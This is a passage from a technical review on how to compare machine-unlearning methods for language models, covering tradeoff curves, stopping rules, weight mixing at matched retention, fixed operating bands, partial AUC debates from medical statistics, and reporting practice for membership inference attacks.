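The published curves are averages over five runs, each of which repeats the whole process, starting with the fine-tuning that teaches the model about the fictitious authors. The search tests different values of α in each run, and the same α can cause more forgetting in one run than in another, so the points from different runs fall at different levels of forgetting. Interpolation makes it possible to average the runs at equal levels. For example, if one run has a retain probability of 0.60 at a forget probability of 0.40, and 0.50 at 0.20, a straight line between these points gives 0.55 at 0.30. Doing this for all five runs on a common grid of forget probabilities gives five retain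 probabilities at each grid point, whose average and spread can then be calculated. The grid covers only the range that all five runs reached, so no run has to be extrapolated beyond its data.

The curves have two limits. Before tracing them, an automatic search chose SCALPEL's other settings, such as the number of features, by the highest value of retention minus forgetting at a single strength. Different settings might have done better at milder strengths. The rival methods RMU and GradDiff also have no coefficient to vary after training, so the search picked a checkpoint instead, and the plots that cover several measures show a single point for each of them. On one of the three models, the best search score was 0.531 for RMU and 0.526 for SCALPEL. The two methods are therefore almost equal by that score, and a reader can't tell which is better at milder strengths. (Mixing an unlearned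 model's parameters with the original ones, as Wang and colleagues did, gives such methods a coefficient too.)

### Stopping a run at a chosen point

Saving and testing many checkpoints of a large model takes a lot of disk space and computing. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, avoid this with an unlearning method that decides during training when to stop. The method, called MASC, goes through the text to be forgotten and compares the probability of each correct next token with those of its strongest competitors:

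p = P(correct token) / (P(correct token) + P(top k competitors))

In the TOFU experiment, k was 10, and a token counted as still dominant if p was above 0.70. For example, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.60 and its ten main competitors a combined 0.20, p is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the token is dominant. Training lowers the probability of dominant tokens, while a second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set close to the original.

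MASC periodically measures the share of dominant tokens in a small sample of 8 to 16 forget examples. It stops once this share falls to a chosen tolerance or below, which was 0.475 for TOFU. A lower tolerance stops the run later, after more forgetting, so the tolerance selects a point along one training run. The tolerance also limits how likely the model is to repeat a text word for word. If a share t of an answer's n tokens is still dominant, the probability of reproducing the whole answer is at most 0.70 to the power of (1 − t)n, with the exponent rounded up. For a 20-token answer and a share of 0.475, the limit is 0.70¹¹, or about 2%. Some answers may exceed this limit because the rule checks an average over a sample. The limit also doesn't cover paraphrases.

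MASC took about 88 seconds on TOFU, while six rival methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. Part of the advantage comes from training only a small add-on to the model, since training all the model's parameters took 141 seconds.

A method that stops automatically still needs a curve. Di Gennaro and colleagues used tolerances from 0.10 to 0.55 on their three datasets, and a developer can't know how much performance the model will lose at a given tolerance without trying several. On MUSE's news articles, MASC lowered the model's score on questions about the forgotten articles from 66 to 19, well below the 33 of a model retrained without them. The score on retained knowledge fell from 55 to 23. A developer who only wanted to match the retrained model should probably have stopped earlier.

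Results can also vary widely between runs that stop at similar steps. On TOFU, MASC stopped after an average of 80 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.5 over five runs. But its main forgetting score, 0.629 on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.142, about five times that of the most variable rival. Forgetting may be changing so quickly around that step that stopping slightly earlier or later greatly changes the score. The stopping rule is also specific to MASC. When Di Gennaro and colleagues monitored the same share of dominant tokens during training with GradDiff and SimNPO, it stayed close to its starting value, so neither method would have triggered the rule.

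### Trajectories and tuned frontiers

All the checkpoints of one run form a training trajectory. A tuned frontier consists of the best tradeoffs from many runs with different settings. Both look like curves on a plot, but they can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. In this invented example, each number is the share of the target capability that a run had removed when it had lost 5% of retention.

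| Learning rate | Removed by method C | Removed by method D |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 74% |
| Default | 65% | 60% |
| High | 62% | 35% |

C is better when researchers plot one trajectory for each method at the default learning rate, but D is better when they plot the frontier over all three learning rates, with 74% against 65%. D is the right choice for a developer who can tune the learning rate. C is safer for one who has to use the default or can run the method only once, because it does reasonably well at every learning rate.

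Changing one setting can greatly affect MASC's results. With ten competitors in the comparison, it reached a forgetting score of 0.700 and a usefulness score of 0.666. With a thousand, the stopping rule ended the run slightly earlier, and the scores were 0.365 and 0.662. Anyone who had tried only the second setting would have underestimated how much the method can forget by about half, at nearly the same usefulness. Continuing the second run might have closed part of the gap, but the published end points aren't enough to tell. Di Gennaro and colleagues call the path of a single run a Pareto frontier, although it covers only one combination of settings.

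Later points on a trajectory can dominate earlier ones. *Neuralyzing the Trace* reports that with GradDiff and RMU, usefulness fell but recovered late in training. The researchers therefore raised the training lengths in their search from 2–10 epochs to 10–30. Shorter runs would have made these methods look worse than they are.

Shkabrii and colleagues tune each method and plot its frontier. They start from the method's published settings, or from those in the benchmark by Dorna and colleagues, and extend the range in both directions until it covers the extremes. All methods use the same model, data and training length. They report the whole frontier because the rule for choosing a single configuration can change how the methods rank, as Dorna and colleagues had warned.

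Neighbouring points on a frontier may come from very different settings, so a developer can't assume that a point between them is available. A coefficient like SCALPEL's, by contrast, moves the model gradually from one point to the next. A frontier also favours lucky results, because it keeps only the best ones. Shkabrii and colleagues use one random seed for all runs, so each point reflects a single run. A method with more settings to tune therefore has more chances of a lucky result. Plain gradient ascent has only a learning rate to tune, while NPO also has a temperature and, on some tests, the weight of the retain loss. Repeating the runs on the frontier with new seeds would show how much of their advantage was due to luck.

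*ShadowBench*, by contrast, kept only one checkpoint per method. It selected the one with the highest perplexity on the forgotten facts from those that had forgotten the target without collapsing. It calls the selected checkpoints Pareto-optimal, but this is true only because the selection rule ensures that no other eligible checkpoint of the same method forgets more. The rule also favours the strong end of each method's range, where a developer who needs high retention would be least likely to look.

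### Choosing which points to test

Every plot should include the untouched model. Setting an intervention's strength to zero does not always reproduce that model, because the intervention's machinery can do damage before it removes anything. *Neuralyzing the Trace* found that a common way of using sparse autoencoders, which replaces the model's internal state with the autoencoder's approximation of it, lowered performance on the retain set even with every feature left in place. SCALPEL therefore subtracts features from the original state instead. Similarly, before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parameters in SGTM, their model was already so poor at biology that an unfiltered model could have matched it with 85% less computing, so it would have been a misleading starting point for a curve.

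At the other end, researchers should increase the strength until the model clearly breaks down or removal stops improving. If the strongest tested setting still leaves the model working well, readers can't know how much more the method could have removed. The broken models are worth plotting even though nobody would use them, because they show how close a chosen setting is to breaking the model.

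A few widely spaced settings are enough to find where the curve bends, and most of the remaining tests can then go there, as in the bisection. Spacing matters for checkpoints too. In the SCALPEL experiments, GradDiff destroyed the model's knowledge of the forget set within the first epoch, so checkpoints saved once per epoch captured only collapsed models. The researchers had to save one every 20 steps to see the transition. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that a lower learning rate also helps, because the model changes less between checkpoints, though the run takes longer.

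Rival methods need to be tuned as carefully as the new one. *Neuralyzing the Trace* used 25 search trials per model for SCALPEL and 20 for its two main rivals, which is close to equal. Di Gennaro and colleagues ran MASC's rivals with published settings but set MASC's own tolerance and loss weights separately for each dataset. Even an equal number of trials isn't perfectly fair, because 20 trials search one setting much more thoroughly than they search five. Researchers can at least give every method the same computing budget and the same rule for choosing settings, and publish the ranges they searched. If a rival's best result is at the edge of its range, they should extend the range before drawing its curve.

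## Comparing methods at matched retention

Tracing a full curve for every method takes many runs, but single points are hard to compare. A compromise is to adjust every method to the same level of retention and compare how much each removes. On a plot with removal on the horizontal axis and retention on the vertical axis, this means finding where each method's curve crosses a horizontal line at the chosen retention level.

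Setting a minimum level of retention is not enough to make methods comparable. Dorna and colleagues allow a model to lose up to 20% of its usefulness, so a model that has lost 1% and one that has lost 19% both pass, even though sacrificing more usefulness makes it much easier to forget the targeted material.

Researchers can also fix the level of removal and compare retention, as Wybitul and colleagues did when they measured collateral damage at equal levels of forgetting. This comparison suits a developer who has to meet a safety requirement. In the invented example, method B loses 6% of retention when it removes 75% of the target capability, and method A loses about 9%.

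### Unlearning with control

The practical difficulty is getting each method to the chosen level. Wang and colleagues found that unlearned models respond so sharply to their training settings that even intensive tuning often failed to reach the retention they wanted. Their alternative, called unlearning with control, adjusts the model after unlearning has finished. It averages the parameters (weights) of the original model with those of the unlearned one:

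mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. If a weight was 0.40 before unlearning and 0.52 after it, α = 0.25 sets it to 0.43. For the four methods plotted, extraction strength changed smoothly with α and mostly in one direction, on both the forget set and the retain set.

1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on the retain set. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.828.
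2. Choose the share τ of this score that every method must keep. Wang and colleagues used 0.90 for Llama-2-7B, which gives a floor of 0.745, and 0.95 for a smaller model, Phi-1.5.
3. Find the largest α at which the mixed model stays above the floor. A smaller α would also pass, but it would bring back more of the target knowledge.
4. Measure the mixed model's extraction strength on the forget set. The method with the lowest score wins.

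The third step uses bisection, which narrows α to within about 0.001 in ten tries. Each try requires only an evaluation, with no further training. Extraction strength is the measure of word-for-word recall that held up best in the paper's comparison of metrics.

### What matching changed

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B models trained to forget 5% of the TOFU data. GD, KL and NPO (negative preference optimisation) include a term that protects the retained answers, but gradient ascent does not. NPO's forgetting updates also shrink as the target answers become less likely. PO trains the model to reply "I don't know".

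| Method | Retain score, unmixed | Forget score, unmixed | Retain score, matched | Forget score, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original model* | 0.828 | 0.774 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |
| KL | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| GD | not given | not given | 0.743 | 0.339 |
| PO | not given | not given | 0.772 | 0.550 |

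Before matching, gradient ascent removed all the target answers, but the model could no longer reproduce any of the answers it was supposed to keep. Mixing in enough of the original model to restore those answers also brought back most of the target answers. After matching, the forget score was only 9% below its original value, compared with 86% for NPO, which had been slightly worse at removal before matching.

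The order depends on the task, however. These are the matched forget scores for the same model at three sizes of forget set.

| Method | 1% to forget | 5% to forget | 10% to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| GD | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| KL | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| PO | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

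When the forget set is 1% of the data, gradient ascent beats NPO. It also beats NPO on Phi-1.5 at 5%, by 0.296 to 0.377. The second win is doubtful because gradient ascent left the forget score almost unchanged on paraphrased versions of the answers (0.235, against 0.237 before unlearning). Wang and colleagues suspect that such wins come from overfitting. More consistently, either GD or KL came first at every forget-set size on Llama-2-7B, although earlier work had often dismissed gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective.

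### How close the match was

The matched retain scores in the 5% experiment run from 0.711 to 0.778, or from 86% to 94% of the original. Four of the six are below the required floor of 0.745. The published search procedure may explain this, because it returns the last α it tried, whether or not that α passed. Here is how a search with three tries might go, using invented scores.

| Try | α | Retain score | Above 0.745? |
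|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.58 | no |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.80 | yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.71 | no |

The procedure would return α = 0.375, although the largest α that passed was 0.250. More tries would shrink the error, unless the score jumps between neighbouring values of α. Returning the largest α that passed would remove the problem.

The loose match probably doesn't matter for the comparison between gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent kept 0.057 more on the retain set, which put it at a disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues repeated the match at other levels, gradient ascent's forget score rose by about 0.019 for each extra 0.01 of retention, so a proper match might lower it by about 0.11. Closing the 0.59 gap between the two methods would require a slope more than five times as steep.

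KL and NPO retained the same amount and differ by only 0.015 on the forget set. That gap is too small to rank one above the other, because the repeat at the same level changed some scores by nearly 0.01.

### A band fixed in advance

Another way to match methods is to define a region of acceptable operating points and take one checkpoint per run from inside it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people and then tried to make them forget some of the cities. A checkpoint was in the band if it met three conditions:

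- accuracy on the forget set of at most 0.15, where guessing among the 12 cities gives 0.083
- accuracy on the retain set of at least 0.8 times the original model's
- perplexity on ordinary sentences of at most 1.2 times the original model's

Kaleem fixed the band before the reported runs, evaluated each run every 20 or 40 steps, and kept the earliest checkpoint inside the band. This leaves little room to choose a checkpoint afterwards because its results look good.

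Taking the earliest checkpoint in the band matches models closely on removal but only loosely on retention, because a run usually enters the band when its forget accuracy drops just below 0.15. On the larger model, one NPO run entered with perplexity at 1.06 times the original, and RMU entered at 1.195 times. Both count as matched, but RMU had done much more damage. A comparison at matched retention would instead need a narrow range for retention and no limit on removal.

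Kaleem wanted the models to behave alike so that any remaining difference would be in something other than behavior. After further training on half of the forgotten people, the in-band NPO models recovered the other half's cities much faster than a model that had never learned them. Two models can therefore match on both axes of an operating point and still differ a great deal in durability.

### The level is itself a choice

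Matching compares all methods at one chosen retention level instead of at a separately chosen point for each. This is fairer, but the ranking can still depend on the level. In the invented example, method A wins at a 3% loss and method B wins at 12%. There is also no agreed level. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) allows a 10% loss for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2-7B. It describes this as the default of Wang and colleagues, who had used 5% for Phi-1.5 and 10% for Llama-2-7B.

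Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, show how much a comparison can depend on the retention level. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and stopped each run when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by a set percentage. With a limit of 0.1%, neither of the two established methods they tested lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point, so they raised the limit to 3% for those methods and kept it at 0.1% for their own method, CIR.

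The unequal limits favour the rivals on removal, so they don't undermine the comparison. After an attempt to retrain the knowledge, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still more than 30 times that of the best rival. The paper's other figure, that CIR disrupts the model 30 times less, is simply the ratio of the two limits.

The retention level also affected how durable the unlearning was. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting lasted if it happened before the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but retraining could usually undo any that happened later. They think this explains why a previous study, which allowed a 5% rise, found almost no durable unlearning. Comparing methods at a 5% rise would show a lot of forgetting that doesn't last, while at 0.1% most methods would cause hardly any forgetting. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error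 on these runs, so it may be different for other models.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the match at several levels. Wang and colleagues did this for the 5% experiment and concluded that the ranking stays the same, but their results for Llama-2-7B don't quite support that. Each cell gives the retain score, then the forget score.

| Method | τ = 0.4 (floor 0.331) | τ = 0.6 (floor 0.497) | τ = 0.9 (floor 0.745) |
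|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.318, 0.000 | 0.470, 0.000 | 0.720, 0.094 |
| NPO | 0.538, 0.189 | 0.644, 0.281 | 0.721, 0.116 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.346, 0.122 | 0.473, 0.158 | 0.765, 0.701 |

KL leaves the least of the target at all three retention levels (GD, not shown, ties with it at 0.4). Gradient ascent leaves less than NPO at the two lower levels but far more at the highest, where it drops to last among the six methods.

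This reversal is probably not real. NPO is well above the floor at the lower levels, so the two methods aren't matched there. Mixing can raise a damaged model's retention, but it can't lower a gentle method's retention to a low floor, because α can't exceed 1. NPO's own scores also look wrong. Its model at τ = 0.9 beats its models at 0.4 and 0.6 on both axes, which shouldn't happen if mixing in more of the original model steadily brings the target back.

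A developer who needs to keep only 40% or 60% of the original score could still use NPO's model from the right-hand column, which leaves 0.116 of the target, less than gradient ascent leaves at either of those levels. Authors can account for this by treating each retention level as a minimum and reporting the best model that meets it. A method's result then can't get worse as the minimum is lowered, so any table where it does contains an error or reflects an incomplete search.

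### Whether mixing shows a method at its best

A mixed model is a diluted version of one particular unlearning run, which may not be the best starting point. In the 5% experiment, gradient ascent ran for five epochs, although the forget score had dropped to zero early on and the later training mostly did damage. Stopping sooner might have given a much better model than running all five epochs and mixing the original back in. The published results include that test for KL but not for gradient ascent. Stopping KL after two epochs and then mixing gave a retain score of 0.793 and a forget score of 0.023, both better than the default run's scores.

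Training settings matter as much. NPO includes a term that protects retained answers. When that term had a weight of 1, the value the method's inventors recommend, NPO's forget score after mixing was 0.606. The score was 0.110 at a weight of 20 and 0.044 at 50. At the recommended weight, NPO would have been only slightly better than gradient ascent, so most of its lead in the main comparison comes from tuning a term that gradient ascent doesn't have.

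Wang and colleagues used one weight per method for all their experiments, but they also published the results for the other weights. The next table compares the reported setting in the 5% experiment with the best published setting that meets the 0.745 floor. Each cell again gives the retain score, then the forget score.

| Method | Reported setting | Best setting above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.721, 0.095 | 0.750, 0.005 |
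| GD | 0.743, 0.339 | 0.749, 0.090 |
| NPO | 0.721, 0.110 | 0.751, 0.102 |

GD moves from well behind NPO to slightly ahead of it. KL's lead grows, but Wang and colleagues tried the most settings for KL, varying its learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as well. Trying more settings can improve a method's best result through luck as well as better tuning.

The choice of settings may have lowered RMU's score more. RMU works at one chosen layer, and Wang and colleagues tried layers 11, 22 and 33 in their main search on Llama-2-7B. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that a badly chosen layer alone can greatly change RMU's score, and its own search on a similar model selected layer 4.

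The alternative is to match methods on their own curves, without mixing. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) varied the settings of RMU, SimNPO and DPO on questions about hazardous knowledge and fitted a curve to each method. It reported that RMU had the best tradeoff where the model stayed reasonably useful. This approach shows what each method can do on its own, but it requires a training run for every point, and "reasonably useful" is a looser standard than a stated share of the original score.

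Mixing still has a good defence because a developer could release the mixed model, and Wang and colleagues suggest doing so. Its score is therefore achievable with the method, though perhaps not the best possible. Researchers can get closer to the best by mixing from several checkpoints and settings, with the same budget for every method. If a method still loses, the starting point is a less plausible explanation.

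### Methods that never qualify

Some methods can't reach the required region at all. This is how the three methods fared against the band in Kaleem.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | two of three runs entered | none in the first attempt |
| Gradient difference (GD) | never entered | never entered |
| RMU | never entered | entered only after the training limit rose from 600 to 1,500 steps |

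Leaving out failed runs would bias the comparison. NPO's third run on GPT-2 reached a forget accuracy of 0.083, but only after perplexity had passed the cap. If that run were omitted, readers would see two successes and assume that the method reliably forgets within the cap.

Kaleem argues that a failure to enter the band is itself a result, and a more informative one than each method's best tradeoff. How close a method came is also useful. On Qwen3, gradient difference reached a forget accuracy of 0.08 at 1.40 times the original perplexity, and a developer with a looser perplexity cap might accept that. RMU on GPT-2 never got forget accuracy below 0.99 before perplexity left the band.

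Relaxing the band afterwards is reasonable if authors disclose it. Kaleem reran NPO and gradient difference on Qwen3 with a perplexity cap of 1.35. All three NPO runs then qualified, but gradient difference still failed. The paper marks the NPO runs with a separate symbol to distinguish them from models that met the original conditions.

With mixing, every method can meet a requirement on retention alone and stay in the table, because a small enough α nearly restores the original model. If a method can't forget selectively, its forget score will have barely changed, like the 0.703 for gradient ascent. Repeating the comparison with a looser retention requirement shows whether the method is useless or only unsuited to a strict limit.

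## Summarising a curve in one number, and the partial AUC debate

Different interventions can win at different retention levels, but readers usually want one winner. A common solution is to reduce each curve to a single number by averaging over all the levels. Medical statisticians have long disagreed about whether such an average should cover the whole curve or only the useful part.

### The area under the ROC curve

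The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, or AUC:

AUC = ∫ TPR(x) dx, for x from 0 to 1

Here x is the false positive rate and TPR(x) is the true positive rate at x. Because x runs from 0 to 1, the area is also the average true positive rate over all false positive rates. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

The same number has a second meaning. Suppose that a safeguard classifier gives these invented scores to four harmful and four harmless requests.

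| Type of request | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Harmless | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Here, the four harmful and four harmless requests form 16 pairs. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four harmless ones, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two. The classifier therefore ranks 13 of the 16 pairs correctly, or 0.8125. The area under the curve is also 0.8125, which is the average of the shares of harmful requests that score above each harmless one (2/4, 3/4, 4/4 and 4/4).

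This makes the AUC convenient, since nobody has to choose a cutoff and the result doesn't depend on how common the disease is. But *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) lists two standard complaints: patients don't come to a doctor in pairs of one ill and one healthy person, and the average includes cutoffs no clinic would use.

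In cancer screening, most of the curve can be irrelevant. About 90 in 100,000 women in Western Europe develop breast cancer each year, according to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020). A test that caught all 90 at 99.9% specificity would also raise about 100 false alarms. At 90% specificity it would raise nearly 10,000, yet nine tenths of the horizontal axis covers even higher false positive rates. The right half of the plot always supplies at least half of the area under the curve, because the true positive rate can't fall as the false positive rate rises.

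### Restricting the area to a useful range

The partial AUC, or pAUC, covers only a chosen range of false positive rates, from x₁ to x₂:

pAUC = ∫ TPR(x) dx, for x from x₁ to x₂

In the example with eight requests, the partial area for false positive rates from 0 to 0.25 is 0.25 × 2/4 = 0.125. That looks tiny only because the range is narrow, and a perfect classifier would get just 0.25. The simplest correction is to divide by the width of the range, which gives the average true positive rate within it, here 0.5. The statistician Donna McClish proposed another, which restores the familiar scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test:

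rescaled pAUC = ½ × (1 + (pAUC − guess) / (perfect − guess))

where "perfect" is the width x₂ − x₁ and "guess" is the area under the diagonal, (x₂² − x₁²)/2. For the example this gives ½ × (1 + 0.094/0.219), or about 0.71. The same classifier on the same range thus scores 0.125, 0.50 or 0.71, so a paper has to specify which version it uses.

Researchers can also restrict the other axis, sensitivity. In *A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests*, Jiang and colleagues (1996) argued that the full area is not meaningful when a test must keep a high sensitivity. Their index averages the specificity over all sensitivities above a chosen minimum. Carrington and colleagues recount that Jiang's team used it to compare a computer program with radiologists at telling malignant from benign growths on mammograms. They set the minimum at 0.9 because missing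 a cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In that range the program did significantly better (p = 0.03), while the difference between the full areas was not significant (p = 0.21).

The two p-values don't measure how large the computer's advantage was, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't prove that the two measures disagree. Still, a hospital that insists on 90% sensitivity would want the first comparison, since the second includes cutoffs it would never consider. The range was also chosen for medical reasons, not because of the shape of the curves.

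### The case against partial areas

A narrower range uses less of the data, which usually makes real differences harder to detect. Parodi and colleagues compared two genes as markers of ovarian cancer in 30 malignant and 23 normal tissue samples. The areas under the full curves were 0.839 and 0.625, a significant difference (p = 0.027). The partial areas for specificities between 0.80 and 1 did not differ significantly (p = 0.141). Only about five of the 23 normal samples fall in that range, so a few unusual ones can change the result.

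They recommend testing the shape of the curves first. In what they call a proper curve, a single number, the diagnostic odds ratio D, determines everything:

TPR = D·x / (D·x + 1 − x)

D is the odds that an ill person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. Raising D lifts the whole curve, so two proper curves never cross between their endpoints, and the one with the larger full area also has the larger partial area in every range. A researcher can then compare the full areas, which gives more statistical power. But a statistical test on 53 samples will often fail to detect that a curve has a different shape.

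In their other example, by contrast, the difference between tests was clearer in the partial areas than in the full areas. They compared two blood markers for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and one marker had a clearly lopsided curve. The full areas, 0.842 and 0.760, differed only marginally (p = 0.043). For specificities above 0.80, the partial areas differed by 0.070 (p < 0.001). Over a range 0.20 wide, that is a difference of 35 percentage points in average sensitivity. So a partial area doesn't always have less power, because it can also leave out the part of the curve where two tests perform alike. Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, describe the loss of efficiency as "perceived" and as one of the things that discourage researchers from using partial areas.

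A more serious objection is that partial AUC depends on the chosen range. Carrington and colleagues describe a comparison by McClish of scan readings made with and without the patient's clinical history. The two differed significantly at a false positive rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. Even within radiology, researchers are interested in different parts of the curve. Jiang and colleagues cared about high sensitivity, while a later study of tumour outlining concluded that false positives mattered more.

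Walter's *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* (2005) examined partial areas in meta-analysis and, on balance, preferred the full area. The partial area was fairly strongly affected by differences between the pooled studies, and it made tests harder to compare, especially when the range was chosen from the data. The full AUC is also both the average sensitivity over all specificities and the average specificity over all sensitivities, whereas the ordinary partial area averages only sensitivity and uses the healthy patients only to set the limits of the range.

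Carrington and colleagues designed the concordant partial AUC to restore this symmetry. It is half the ordinary partial area plus half the area measured sideways, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot:

pAUC_c = ½ ∫ TPR(x) dx + ½ ∫ specificity(y) dy

The first integral runs over the chosen range of false positive rates, and the second over the true positive rates that the curve passes through in that range. In the example with eight requests, the true positive rate rises from 0 to 0.5 as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 0.25.

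| Part of the curve | Ordinary partial area | Sideways partial area | Concordant partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate 0 to 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.5000 | 0.3125 |
| False positive rate 0.25 to 1 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.5000 |
| Sum | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |

Each of the three versions sums to the full AUC across the whole curve, but only the concordant one weights sensitivity and specificity equally. It also has a matching interpretation in terms of correctly ranked pairs. It still requires choosing a range, and it complicates comparisons because two tests compared over the same false positive rates usually pass through different true positive rates, so the second integral covers a different range for each test.

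Two curves with the same full or partial area can also perform differently at most cutoffs. Füzéry, Levin and colleagues (2013), in *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, therefore say researchers should always look at the plot as well. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, would replace areas altogether with net benefit, which gives false positives an explicit weight.

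### Areas for the two invented methods

The same calculation applies to the invented unlearning methods A and B. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and multiplies the width of each stretch by the average height of its two ends. For example, between losses of 3% and 6%, method A's removal rises from 55% to 70%, so the area under that stretch is 3 × 62.5 = 187.5.

| Retention lost | Width | Area for A | Area for B |
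|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 to 3% | 2 | 85 | 45 |
| 3 to 6% | 3 | 187.5 | 165 |
| 6 to 12% | 6 | 450 | 501 |
| 12 to 25% | 13 | 1,105 | 1,228.5 |

Dividing the total by the width of the range gives the mean removal.

| Range of losses | Mean removal, A | Mean removal, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6% | **47.9%** | 35.8% |
| 0 to 12% | **61.5%** | 59.7% |
| 0 to 25% | 73.7% | **77.8%** |

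B scores better than A over the full range but worse over the narrow one. Roughly 60% of A's full area and 63% of B's come from losses between 12% and 25%, because that stretch is the widest, yet few developers would want a model that damaged. A scores better over any range that starts at zero and ends below about 13.8%.

The area in the middle row favours A because A leads at small losses, even though B removes 92% at a loss of 12% and A removes only 80%. A developer who is sure they can give up 12% should choose B, since A's lead at small losses is of no use to them. An average from 0 to 12% suits someone who doesn't yet know how much loss will be acceptable and considers every value up to 12% equally likely.

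A range that ends at 6% favours method A and one that ends at 25% favours B, so picking the range after seeing the curves is another form of selective cutoff reporting. Authors should fix the range before the experiment and give a reason that doesn't depend on the results, as Jiang and colleagues did with their 90%.

The area under an unlearning curve also can't be read as a probability, an advantage the AUC has, because there are no positive and negative cases to pair. It is an average that gives each unit on the loss axis the same weight, so switching that axis from prediction error to perplexity can change which method scores best.

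### How privacy research changed its habits

Researchers who study membership inference have already had this debate. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in a model's training data. Most papers used to summarise these attacks by accuracy or AUC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that both measures can be misleading.

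They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 aside. A well-known simple attack, which guesses that pictures with a low prediction error were in the training data, was right about 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. It was good only at recognising pictures the model had not seen. At false positive rates below 20%, it did no better than chance.

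Their hypothetical counterexample is an attack that identifies 0.1% of the training records with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, though the paper puts it at about 51%. By AUC, this attack is weaker than the simple one, even though it exposes one person in a thousand.

Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to plot the full ROC curve on logarithmic scales, so that the range from 0.01% to 0.1% takes up as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. They said researchers could also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as a quick summary, but not in place of the curve.

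Recent papers have taken this up. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) compares a new attack with earlier ones when the attacker has the model's parameters but doesn't know how it was trained. These are two of the attacks on a model trained with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Attack | AUC | Training pictures found at a 0.01% false positive rate | Found with no false positives |
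|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm-loss | 0.81 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 2.76% | 1.41% |

Xia and colleagues give a rough scale for medical tests on which an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 is good, so both attacks would rate as good. The pool contained 25,000 training pictures and 55,000 others. At a 0.01% false positive rate, each attack wrongly flags five or six of the others, but GradNorm-loss correctly identifies about 28 training pictures and ImpMIA about 690.

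The order can even reverse. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 kinds of picture instead of 10, an attack called RMIA had the highest AUC, 0.97 to ImpMIA's 0.95. But at the strict setting, RMIA found 6.73% of the training pictures and ImpMIA found 14.86%.

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) also plots curves on logarithmic scales and uses the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate as its main number. Training with randomly altered copies of the pictures, a standard way to prevent memorising, cut the true positive rate from 19.56% to 0.18%. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the attack barely worked after this change.

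Researchers still haven't agreed on a false positive rate at which to report results. Golbari and colleagues use 0.01%, Rahmani and colleagues use 0.1%, and *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports results at 1% alongside the AUC. Readers can't compare results reported at different rates, which is a good reason to insist on the full curve. Very low rates are also hard to measure. With 55,000 pictures outside the training data, a rate of 0.01% corresponds to only five or six false positives, and two more or fewer would noticeably move the cutoff.

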